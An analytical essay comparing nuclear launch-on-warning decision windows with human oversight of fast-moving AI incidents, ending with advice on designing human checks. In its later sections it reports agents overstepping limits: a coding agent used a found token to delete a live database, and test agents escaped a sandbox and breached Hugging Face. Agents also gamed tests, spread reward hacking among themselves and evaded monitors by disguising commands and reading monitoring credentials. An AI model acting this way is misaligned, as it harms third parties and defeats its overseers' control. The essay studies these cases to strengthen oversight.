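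Ford is not sure that Blair is right about this, but he takes the argument seriously. Blair wanted to make a quick launch impossible, while Ford would keep the option and spend money on command posts and communications that could survive an attack, so that a president would feel less pressure to launch quickly. A leader who could ride out an attack would be less likely to launch on a false alarm, and an enemy would have less hope of escaping retaliation. This would reduce both of the dangers Ford describes.

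Ford admits that this looked hopeless during the Cold War. The US military planned a buried radio network called Sanguine to reach submarines after an attack, but cancelled it because the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the US could add antennas. Ford thought smaller arsenals had improved the chances of success. The US war plan reportedly covered about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 but only 2,500 in 1995, and the New START treaty was about to limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

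That part of his case is less convincing now. New START expired early in 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that both arsenals could now grow for the first time in decades. Even 1,550 warheads could have hit fifty command posts thirty times each. Mobile or airborne command posts seem a better option than buried ones, and they would not need to preserve the whole war plan. To remove the pressure to launch early, a president needs confidence that somebody could order some retaliation a day later.

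Ford's other suggestion is missile defence. A country that can shoot down a few missiles has less reason to respond to a warning of a few missiles. Such a defence might have helped with the five missiles reported by the Soviet satellite in 1983 or the single rocket of 1995, but not with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when American screens showed mass attacks. Ford acknowledges that a defence able to stop a mass attack might tempt its owner to strike first.

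### Ordering now and launching later

A leader who expects to die in the first few minutes could order a retaliation that takes effect only if nuclear weapons explode. The Soviet preliminary command worked partly on this principle. Such an order delays retaliation until impact. It also requires a different kind of evidence, from explosion sensors that are unlikely to share a fault with the sensors that detect missiles.

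But someone or something has to confirm the explosions and release the weapons, and the leader may no longer be alive to cancel the order. If officers do it, the leader has delegated the most important decision of the war. If a machine does it, the country has built something close to the Dead Hand that Soviet leaders apparently turned down. An enemy would also have a reason to block or forge the confirmation.

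A more radical version would let a leader cancel an attack after launch. Engineers already fit test missiles with radio-controlled devices that destroy them if they stray, and according to Blair, Soviet submarine missiles carried something similar for the first part of their flight. In principle, such devices could give a leader most of the flight time to undo a mistake. Ford raises two objections that seem strong. An enemy might learn to send the destruct signal. The other side would also see the launch, and if it launches on warning too, its missiles could be in the air before the first ones were destroyed.

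### Lower alert

Taking weapons off alert, or "de-alerting", means making them physically unable to launch for some time after an order. The mildest proposal is a switch in each silo that shuts out launch signals, which would delay a launch by a few minutes. Crews could also remove electrical parts from submarine missiles, or put to sea without the guidance sets. The Canberra Commission, an international panel convened by Australia, went furthest in 1996 and recommended separating all warheads from their missiles. Sagan suggested that a civilian agency might keep the warheads until a war, much as one did in the late 1940s.

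Supporters of de-alerting point to 1991, when Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off high alert. Ford replies that most of those weapons were due for scrapping, and that it is easy to de-alert weapons a country does not want to keep. This slightly understates the precedent, because the United States took its strategic bombers off fifteen-minute alert the same year, kept many of them, and has never put them back on full-time alert.

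The main objection to lowering alert levels is that it might make a crisis worse. If both sides have taken their weapons off alert, each will want to restore them before the other does, and whoever finishes first may be tempted to attack before the other is ready. Ford compares this with 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on moving before Russia had finished mobilising. The Obama administration accepted the argument in its 2010 review of nuclear policy and kept almost all the ICBMs on alert, although Obama had promised as a candidate to end "hair-trigger alert".

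Storage also creates new targets. An attacker could hit a few warhead depots instead of hundreds of silos, and might manage it with conventional weapons. Submarines that had to return to port to collect their warheads would lose the concealment that makes them useful.

Verification and its absence both create risks. If each side can see the other's weapons, it may race to rearm at the first sign that the other is doing so. If neither can, each has a reason to keep a few missiles ready in secret. In Ford's worst case, both sides cheat and each believes it is the only one cheating.

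Blair conceded much of this, including that de-alerted forces would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting" and that crews without recent practice would make more mistakes during it. He proposed keeping the reserve weapons dispersed and well protected, and bringing forces back to readiness in stages. The weapons already on alert, together with hidden ones that an enemy could not destroy, would keep the situation stable while the rest were made ready. In reply, Sagan accepted that nuclear weapons may have made deliberate war less likely, but thought that the complicated, fast-reacting arsenals built to deter it had made accidental war more likely. A race to raise readiness is also possible under the present arrangement, because both countries can still send bombers and extra submarines to war stations in a crisis.

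The race argument seems strong against disarming everything at once but fairly weak against a delay on the silo missiles alone. Winning a race is valuable only if the winner can then prevent retaliation, which it can't do if armed submarines stay at sea. The winner could destroy the silo missiles, but an attacker could do that today if the president chose to ride out the attack.

The benefit also levels off quickly. A delay of about an hour outlasts the flight of any incoming ICBM, so it rules out launching the delayed missiles on a false alarm. A delay of a month would do little more against false alarms and would bring in most of the problems with depots. An American delay can prevent an American mistake even if Russia can't verify it. Verification becomes essential only if the United States wants Russia to do the same, and Russian experts whom Ford cites called the task of matching re-alerting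 times while checking compliance "almost insoluble". Russia relies more on land-based missiles, so it would give up more by accepting an hour's delay on silos.

### Doing without the silos

Retiring the silo missiles would remove the target that creates most of the time pressure, and would be much harder to reverse during an alarm than a policy or a switch. Supporters of the silos answer that they force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads against the middle of the country. Without them, an enemy would need to hit only a handful of bomber and submarine bases, and the United States would depend heavily on its submarines staying hidden.

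Both sides have a point about vulnerability, since missiles in known positions may invite an attack in a crisis, when an enemy would gain by destroying them, but also make the attack much larger and harder to hide. On false alarms, the case for retiring them is stronger. But if Blair was right about the command system, retirement would not fully solve the problem, because a president warned of submarine missiles heading for Washington would still fear losing the chance to respond. A country could instead make its land missiles mobile, as Russia has done with many of its missiles. The 2010 US review said officials were exploring ways of basing ICBMs that would make them harder to destroy.

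### Notices and hotlines

Advance notice of a missile launch can prevent an alarm, and with it the need for a fast decision. Washington and Moscow have run centres since 1987 that exchange official messages around the clock, and under a 1988 agreement these include notices of ballistic missile launches. Such a notice might have spared NORAD the alarm of March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew fired real missiles in an exercise. Notices can't prevent false alarms caused by a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds. They also have to reach the radar crew, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently never did.

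Two more ambitious projects would have let each side see some of the other's warning data. One was a pair of joint satellites, which the Pentagon stopped funding in 2004 after cost overruns and friction between the agencies. The other was a data exchange centre, which Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up in 2000. A dispute over who would be liable for American contractors in Russia held it up for years, and it had still not opened when Ford wrote a decade later. He points out that nobody had found a strategic reason against either project, which suggests that the idea was sound but that the governments gave it little priority.

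The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963. A 1971 agreement added procedures for explaining accidents and other alarming events, and in 1976 the two countries signed the protocol mentioned earlier on urgent nuclear messages. It took effect in March 1977 and, according to the National Security Archive, may have stayed entirely secret until an archive released it in 2013.

A direct line is less useful for checking a missile warning than for explaining actions that the other side can see and might misread. A president with seven and a half minutes could ask Moscow whether it had attacked, but a government that had attacked would also say no. On 11 September 2001, American officials used the message centre to tell Russia that their sudden military alert had nothing to do with Russia. A similar message might have eased the worry Marshall Shulman raised in 1979 about how one side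 would react if the other launched aircraft because of a false alarm.

Ford also makes the more general point that better relations reduce the danger even without any change to the missiles, because officials are then less inclined to believe an ambiguous warning.

### What governments say they would do

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) says that the country can launch while an attack is under way but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. It directs the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack, but it also keeps the ICBMs on daily alert. These statements are compatible because having an option is different from planning to use it. *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024) explains that the public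 report summarises classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued in April 2024, so the public report is not enough to settle Blair's complaint about "jamming" the president.

The Trump administration began its own nuclear strategy review in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the official in charge, Elbridge Colby, wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. This would affect Russian and Chinese decision windows more than the American one, because their leaders have less reason to launch on a warning if their missiles are in less danger from an American strike.

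Colby also wants more options for limited nuclear strikes in a regional war. The association, which campaigns for arms control, welcomes the first change and strongly opposes the second. So do two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they asked the defence secretary in November to drop the plans for more tactical weapons. None of the reported changes would take the silo missiles off alert.

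Russia has declared more than the United States but revealed less about its practice. Its doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" of an attack, but neither the 2020 clause nor the one added in 2024 defines reliable data or specifies whether a satellite report would be enough. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that its procedures emphasised retaliation and delay. He doubts that Washington would have believed it, because Americans were so sceptical of the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. A policy of waiting therefore protects a country from its own false alarms but does little to calm an opponent who expects it to launch without waiting.

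The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power have said since the early 2020s that China is moving in the other direction, towards launch on warning, under the name "early warning counterstrike". For decades China reportedly kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made it the largest working example of low alert. Its declared policy is still never to use nuclear weapons first, and launching on warning would be consistent with that policy only if the warning were correct.

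The Pentagon has its own reasons to stress the threat. Building warning satellites and silos gives Chinese leaders the option to launch on a warning and exposes them to false alarms, but it does not prove that they would launch.

### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons as militaries adopt artificial intelligence. These promises cover different parts of the process, though they sound similar.

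| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning data? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022, repeated in 2024 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably, if the action is "critical" | National policy |
| US defence law for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, through positive human action | Not clearly | Statement of policy |
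| Britain and France | Much the same actions as in the US policy | Probably, as above | National policy |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not by name | Not binding |
| Parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in early-warning systems | Yes, by name | Not binding on nuclear-armed states |

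The United States and China made the narrowest promise. It would allow an AI system to examine the satellite data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response for a president to approve. The agreement between the two rivals is still useful because it rules out a fully automatic launch.

The American policy goes further by including the word "informing". But it does not specify which actions are critical or what the person has to be able to do, and the 2025 law is even vaguer. Suppose software discards most of the satellites' detections and shows a crew only the few that look like missiles. A person still sees a report and approves it, so this might satisfy the policy even though nobody has looked at what the software discarded.

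In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which briefs the president during an attack, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped analyse and interpret "vast data streams". It is unclear from the statement whether those streams include missile warnings.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies saying these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It describes the dangers more fully than the other texts, including shorter response times, misleading outputs and automation bias. Its demand covers command, control and communications but does not mention early warning, and it asks governments only to report voluntarily. It cites promises from the United States,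 China, Britain and France, but none from Russia.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear weapon state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. The United States voted against a demand that looks close to its own policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to a wider American objection to international control of the technology. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The disagreement therefore seems to be mainly about who sets the rules. The Assembly put the nuclear question on the provisional agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026.

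On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. Their declaration lists early-warning systems among the areas where AI could raise the risk, as the Associated Press reported in WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

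None of these texts sets a minimum time for the human decision or requires that the person be able to see the sensor data behind an AI system's conclusion. Supporters of AI in warning systems would say that faster analysis gives leaders more time. In the time budget given earlier, an instant assessment would save at most three minutes. Trusting the software's reading of the satellite data enough to stop waiting for the radars would save more, about ten minutes. An official could do that and still keep every promise in the table, but would no longer have a second sensor to check the first.

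## How fast AI incidents move and where the nuclear comparison fails

A president's deadline depends on a missile's flight time, which varies only within fairly narrow limits. AI incidents have no common timescale. In one of two incidents that companies documented in 2026, the damage took nine seconds, while in the other the first warning came about two weeks before serious harm.

The useful measure for a human check is the time from the first sign of trouble to serious harm. In a missile attack, that time clearly starts when a satellite reports a launch. In an AI incident, the start is often debatable because the first sign may look like ordinary work, or nobody may be watching for it.

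### Nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands itself, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to the cloud host, Railway. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is quick for a person, but ten minutes is about 67 times as long as the deletion took.

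Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees on the main facts. The request carried valid credentials, so Railway's system treated it like any other. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Railway explained in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that an agent goes on to the next step where a person would hesitate before a bad command.

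Railway later recovered all the data, but by then Crane had gone back to a three-month-old backup and people had arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no bookings for.

Nobody received a warning before the data was gone. None of the cases here has timings precise enough to show harm within a second of the first sign, but the difference between one second and nine matters little for a human check.

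### One intrusion at three speeds

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took much longer. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some exercises were impossible, and agents working on them looked for ways to cheat and found a route to the internet through a shared store of software packages.

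The agents then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives many of the times to the minute.

One of the faster steps took 29 minutes, about the flight time of an ICBM. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially built file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face machine processed the file and leaked confidential data. By 05:04, agents had posted working credentials where other agents could use them.

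A Google DeepMind experiment moved at a similar speed. One hundred agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a hole in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions spread to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes, according to the news site tbreak. This is evidence of how fast a bad idea can spread among agents, but because it was a case study rather than a live incident, it isn't evidence of how fast serious harm follows.

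OpenAI had more time on 19 July, when agents attacked its own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC. Agents stole access tokens and read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, and had full control of an underlying machine by 15:59. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

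The Hugging Face breach as a whole lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. It contains about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds.

OpenAI's first warning came well before that, on 27 June, when its monitoring tool reported agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

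By 5 July the agents' activity had knocked the package store offline, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the store, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July. They stole Hugging Face's credentials three days later, two weeks after the first alert. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July.

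| Time to serious harm | Timed case | First sign | Harm | Chance for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | None timed this finely | – | – | None |
| Seconds | PocketOS, 24 April | None before the deletion | Loss of live data after nine seconds | None |
| Minutes | Hugging Face, 11 July | Upload of the file | Shared credentials after 29 minutes | Only for someone already watching |
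| Hours | OpenAI, 19 July | Alert at 12:03 | Theft of 956 secrets after 2 hours 40 minutes | Good |
| Days | Hugging Face breach | Alert on 27 June | Theft of credentials after two weeks | Very good |

Only the "minutes" row resembles a missile attack. In the two slower cases, people had far more time than a president would have, but still acted too late. More time would probably not have helped on 27 June, because the staff had already investigated and decided to let the run continue.

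OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 19 July had counted as one of these, the rule would have stopped the runs by about 12:33. Even if it had taken another 30 minutes to notify staff, which is the company's target, the pause would have come well before the theft. The rule might not have been fast enough for the 29-minute case.

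OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but they already had two weeks' warning, so the new rule about pausing probably matters more than an earlier alert.

### Deadlines for telling the government

Governments have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but these start only once a developer knows about the incident. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has applied since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (statute text on CounselStack).

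New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they determine, or reasonably believe, that one has occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

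The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 suggests a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

None of these deadlines helps anyone decide whether to stop an agent. Even 24 hours is more than four times as long as OpenAI took to begin stopping the runs on 19 July.

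Whether the Hugging Face breach counted as a critical safety incident is a legal question. If it did, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, 24 days after the agents first stole credentials. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either deadline.

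The reports are mainly useful for learning and follow-up. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they are meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner." New York will ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. From 2028 the state will also publish an anonymised annual report. A similar rule could have helped NORAD, which before June 1980 kept no records of false messages from its own computers.

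A report might still help during an incident that lasts for days, because the authorities could warn other possible victims. The agents used exposed credentials from several services besides Hugging Face. But someone has to discover the incident first, and unless lives are at risk, the developer has at least 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California.

### Six differences

| Feature | Missile warning | AI incidents |
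|---|---|---|
| How often alarms occur | 147 possible threats in 18 months, four of them serious | Constant signals, often filtered by software |
| Signature of a real event | Known from earlier missile tests | Can look like permitted work |
| Urgent act | Launching | Stopping |
| Can it be undone? | No | Usually, although the harm may be permanent |
| Who has authority | In the United States, the president | Several companies, each with part of it |
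| Independence of checks | Different sensors, some sharing computers | Agents can influence one another and may reach the monitors |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company receives so many security signals that it uses language models to separate the real ones from "the daily noise". This system first detected the breach. Real AI incidents are also much more common than nuclear attacks, so an alarm about one starts with a better chance of being true.

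The three alerts OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came from agents doing something they should not have. This makes the alarms look more reliable than they probably are, because OpenAI had no reason to include unrelated false alarms. Still, the mistake on 27 June was the opposite of NORAD's problem, because the staff had a true alarm and did too little about it.

A rocket launch is easier to recognise than an agent that has gone too far in a hacking test. A large rocket engine produces heat that satellites can compare with earlier launches, whereas the agent is supposed to be hacking. The responders knew that the activity was real and had to decide whether it was acceptable. Their problem was closer to the Norwegian rocket of 1995 than to the faulty chip of 1980. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation,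 so its staff had no earlier case to compare it with.

The most important difference is probably that a president under time pressure is deciding whether to launch missiles, while someone responding to an AI incident is usually deciding whether to stop something.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that acting in time would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting makes sense if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives:

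p > C / (C + H)

For example, if a mistaken launch would do ten times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the president should be at least 91% sure the attack is real before launching. If an unnecessary pause in a test does a hundredth as much harm as a breach, responders should pause whenever the probability of a breach is above about 1%. These ratios are only illustrations, but it is hard to think of realistic ones under which responders should wait for as much certainty as a president.

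However, stopping an agent can do harm if it is halfway through moving a company's data or defending a network against an attack. Hugging Face used AI both to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it, so a general shutdown of its AI systems would have removed some of its defences.

*Reversibility.* People can usually restart an AI system after a false alarm, but they may restart it too early. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after taking the package store offline, and within about a day agents were on the internet. Some harm can be reversed. Railway recovered the deleted database, and Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials. It is harder to confirm that no copies remain of the four private code repositories the agents downloaded.

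*Authority.* Nobody had to approve the whole sequence of steps in the PocketOS case. Anthropic had made the model, Cursor supplied the coding tool, PocketOS had stored the token, and Railway carried out the deletion.

Hugging Face could defend its own systems during the breach, but it could not stop the OpenAI agents responsible. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know the agents were its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Authority inside OpenAI was also unclear, so the company now plans to specify who can pause or end such activity.

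### When the checks influence each other

A shared fault can make two sensors much less useful, as the earlier calculations showed. AI agents can also lose their independence by communicating. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of the ExploitGym agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group, and that several copies may misbehave together.

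Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how one agent's cheating affects others. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, although the instructions forbade this.

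Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose two agents each have a 7% chance of cheating. If they are independent, both will cheat in about one case in 200. If the second agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing that the first one's cheating was accepted, both will cheat in about one case in 15. The second agent then provides almost no protection against the first one's cheating.

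An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and may also learn from the record how to pass the faulty test. The second explanation would help explain why agents copy cheats that the reviewer has rejected.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread, with 12% of agents cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

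The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The large networks used only gpt-5.6-luna, and all 3,055 of their agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. More importantly for the comparison with missile warning, most of these agents were solving problems rather than assessing alarms. The study is good evidence that agents that see each other's work are not independent, but only indirect evidence about how they would perform as monitors.

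Agents can also influence each other for the better. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents checked the fake proofs, warned others and filed complaints without prompting from people.

Agents may also be able to interfere with the evidence of their actions, whereas a missile cannot edit the radar data about itself. The secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Both findings could be correct if the monitors used a separate record, but an investigator would need to know which record to trust.

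The most convincing check was a comparison of the two companies' evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. The comparison was fairly close to dual phenomenology, because each company collected its evidence separately, but it came a week after the intrusion had ended.

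### Does the nuclear precedent mislead?

The best argument that the nuclear comparison fails is about what people should do when they are unsure. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has warned that current institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. The warning does not mention nuclear weapons, and the rest of this argument is this report's own.

In the nuclear stories, people are mostly praised for waiting. Petrov reported that the alarm was false, and the Pentagon duty officer in October 1979 held back because no second radar had confirmed the launch. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June acted similarly. They investigated, found an explanation that seemed acceptable and decided against drastic action. That would be sensible if the alternative were launching a missile, but here it was pausing a test. Training a company's staff on the nuclear cases could make them more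 likely to let a test continue when they should pause it.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig makes the strongest case that the precedent is still useful. He argues that a command system's design and the assumptions behind its procedures may matter more than whether its technology is old-fashioned or uses sophisticated AI.

Podvig was writing about nuclear command, so applying his argument to AI incidents in general is also my own extension. His argument seems to fit the events of 27 June well. OpenAI's staff apparently assumed that strange behaviour in a hacking test was part of the test, and continued the run even after finding that agents were communicating and using the package store to reach other systems. Like the officers in June 1980, they had useful evidence but did not act on it.

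The two arguments are compatible. The nuclear record can help explain why people fail to act on good evidence, even though its usual lesson, to wait, is often wrong for an AI incident. It is much less useful when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. The closest nuclear parallel is the Soviet equipment that physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, it did not depend on anyone noticing a mistake in time.

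## Designing a human check for a fast AI incident

Anyone setting up a human check on an AI system needs to know how long the system would take to do irreversible harm, and how long a person would take to find out and stop it. If the harm comes first, giving the person more training or authority will not help.

### Time the harm

The designer can start by listing the worst things the system could do with its current access, such as deleting data, sending money or publishing private files. Engineers can then run each action in a copy of the system and measure the time between the first sign a monitor could detect and irreversible damage. The fastest plausible run matters more than the average. In the 2026 incidents, this time ranged from zero, at PocketOS, to two weeks.

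Nuclear planners could estimate the time available for a decision more easily than the designer of an AI check can, because physics largely fixes a missile's flight time. Their estimates of the president's decision window still ranged from two to ten minutes, partly because they started and stopped the clock at different points. The designer should therefore record when the window starts and ends. The nuclear record offers no method for a system whose speed can change with every new model. The designer should measure the window again after each new model or permission.

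If a person would have only seconds to act, they cannot be the check. The designer can try to lengthen that time, as Railway did by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions. Adding time will often cost less than paying people to watch.

### Time the people

An alert has to go out, and someone has to answer it, log in, read the evidence, decide, and order a stop, which then has to take effect. Unannounced drills, including some at night and on holidays, are the only reliable way to measure how long this takes. The designer should plan around the slow results, such as the slowest one in twenty.

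NORAD's times would be an optimistic benchmark. In November 1979, its officers were awake, at their desks and looking at the sensor data, and their formal assessment still took about eight minutes. An engineer woken at home will probably need longer. Bruce Blair's report that emergency calls often failed to reach the president's key advisers is more relevant, though it is one persistent critic's account.

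A second person on call helps less than it seems to. If two people each miss one call in five for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same call only one time in 25. But two engineers in the same city are likely to be asleep at the same time. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test run if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short period, which would help whatever their reason for not responding.

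Stopping an AI system can also take days. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the whole exercise the next day. But the company had no reports until 23 July that all work involving that family of models had shut down, and six days later it found and shut down one more version. Nobody can say how long a full stop would take unless they have a list of what is running. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt runs by the type of work, agent or test.

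### What may happen before anyone answers

Strategic Air Command let its duty officer start the bombers' engines on any warning because the crews could shut them down again. By the same reasoning, software could act alone to pause an agent, freeze a credential or block outgoing traffic, but a person should approve wiping machines or deleting a model.

The precedent's flaw appeared on 3 June 1980, when a command aircraft took off because a conference had begun, although NORAD had already said the data were false. An automatic step should depend on evidence of an incident rather than on whether a meeting has started, and people should be able to cancel it once that evidence is gone.

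The rule used earlier for stopping an agent can also show when to pause automatically. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the harm the system would do while people deliberate. L covers only the harm during the review, because the reviewer can still stop a real incident at the end of it. The automatic pause is cheaper if:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a faulty agent does $20,000 of harm a minute and a needless pause costs $30,000. The reviewer needs twelve minutes: five to answer the alert, six to read the evidence and one to stop the agent. L, the harm done in that time, is then $240,000, and the system should pause by itself if the chance of a real incident is above 11%. If someone is already at a desk and can do all three steps in two minutes, L falls to $40,000 and the threshold rises to 43%.

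So a well-staffed check needs less automation and lowers the expected cost of an alarm. For an alarm with a 20% chance of being real, the best policy with the slow reviewer is to pause automatically, at an expected cost of $24,000. With the fast reviewer, the best policy is to wait, at an expected cost of $8,000. The company could therefore afford to pay roughly $16,000 per alarm for the faster review.

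These figures are based on five assumptions: harm accumulates steadily, a pause stops it completely, a needless pause causes the same loss however long it lasts, the reviewer is always right, and pausing hurts nobody. Some of these assumptions are different in the table.

| Assumption | Threshold with a 12-minute review | Threshold with a 2-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Steady harm, fixed cost of a pause | 11% | 43% |
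| A needless pause costs $2,500 a minute | 11% | 11% |
| Harm doubles each minute | 0.04% | 33% |
| Harm doubles each minute, up to $5 million in total | 0.6% | 33% |
| A needless pause costs $200,000, including risk to patients | 45% | 83% |

Review time makes no difference in the second row, because a faster review also shortens a needless pause. Most real pauses probably cause both a fixed loss, such as work that has to be restarted, and a further loss for each minute they last.

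Doubling has a much larger effect. If the agent does $20,000 of harm in the first minute, $40,000 in the second and so on, the total after twelve minutes is about $82 million. Pausing would then make sense even if the alarm had only one chance in 2,700 of being real, which in practice means almost any alarm. No harm doubles indefinitely, but if it stopped at $5 million, which the agent would reach in about eight minutes, the threshold for pausing would still be below 1%. With a two-minute review, doubling lowers the threshold only from 43% to 33%, so a fast reviewer is especially valuable against harm that spreads.

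The last row might describe a hospital that uses an AI system to check drug doses. Even these thresholds are probably too low, because they leave out any harm the pause does to patients when the alarm is real. Suppose the staff could use the twelve minutes to switch safely to checking doses by hand. An abrupt stop would then add $170,000 of risk to patients whether or not the alarm was real, and the threshold would be 74%. If the added risk were above $240,000, an automatic pause would be the wrong choice even for an alarm that was certainly real.

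A hospital might reasonably refuse to put a number on patients' safety this way, but it still has to choose between the two risks. It would do better to arrange something milder than a full pause. For example, the system could keep giving advice but lose the ability to change prescriptions, and staff could practise working without it.

### A second signal for drastic acts

The best source for p is a record of past alarms. If one in 40 turned out to be real, p is 2.5%, which is below both of the original thresholds. Suppose a second signal appears in 90% of real incidents and 5% of false alarms. When both signals appear, the chance of a real incident rises to 32%, which is enough to justify an automatic pause if the review takes twelve minutes, but not if it takes two.

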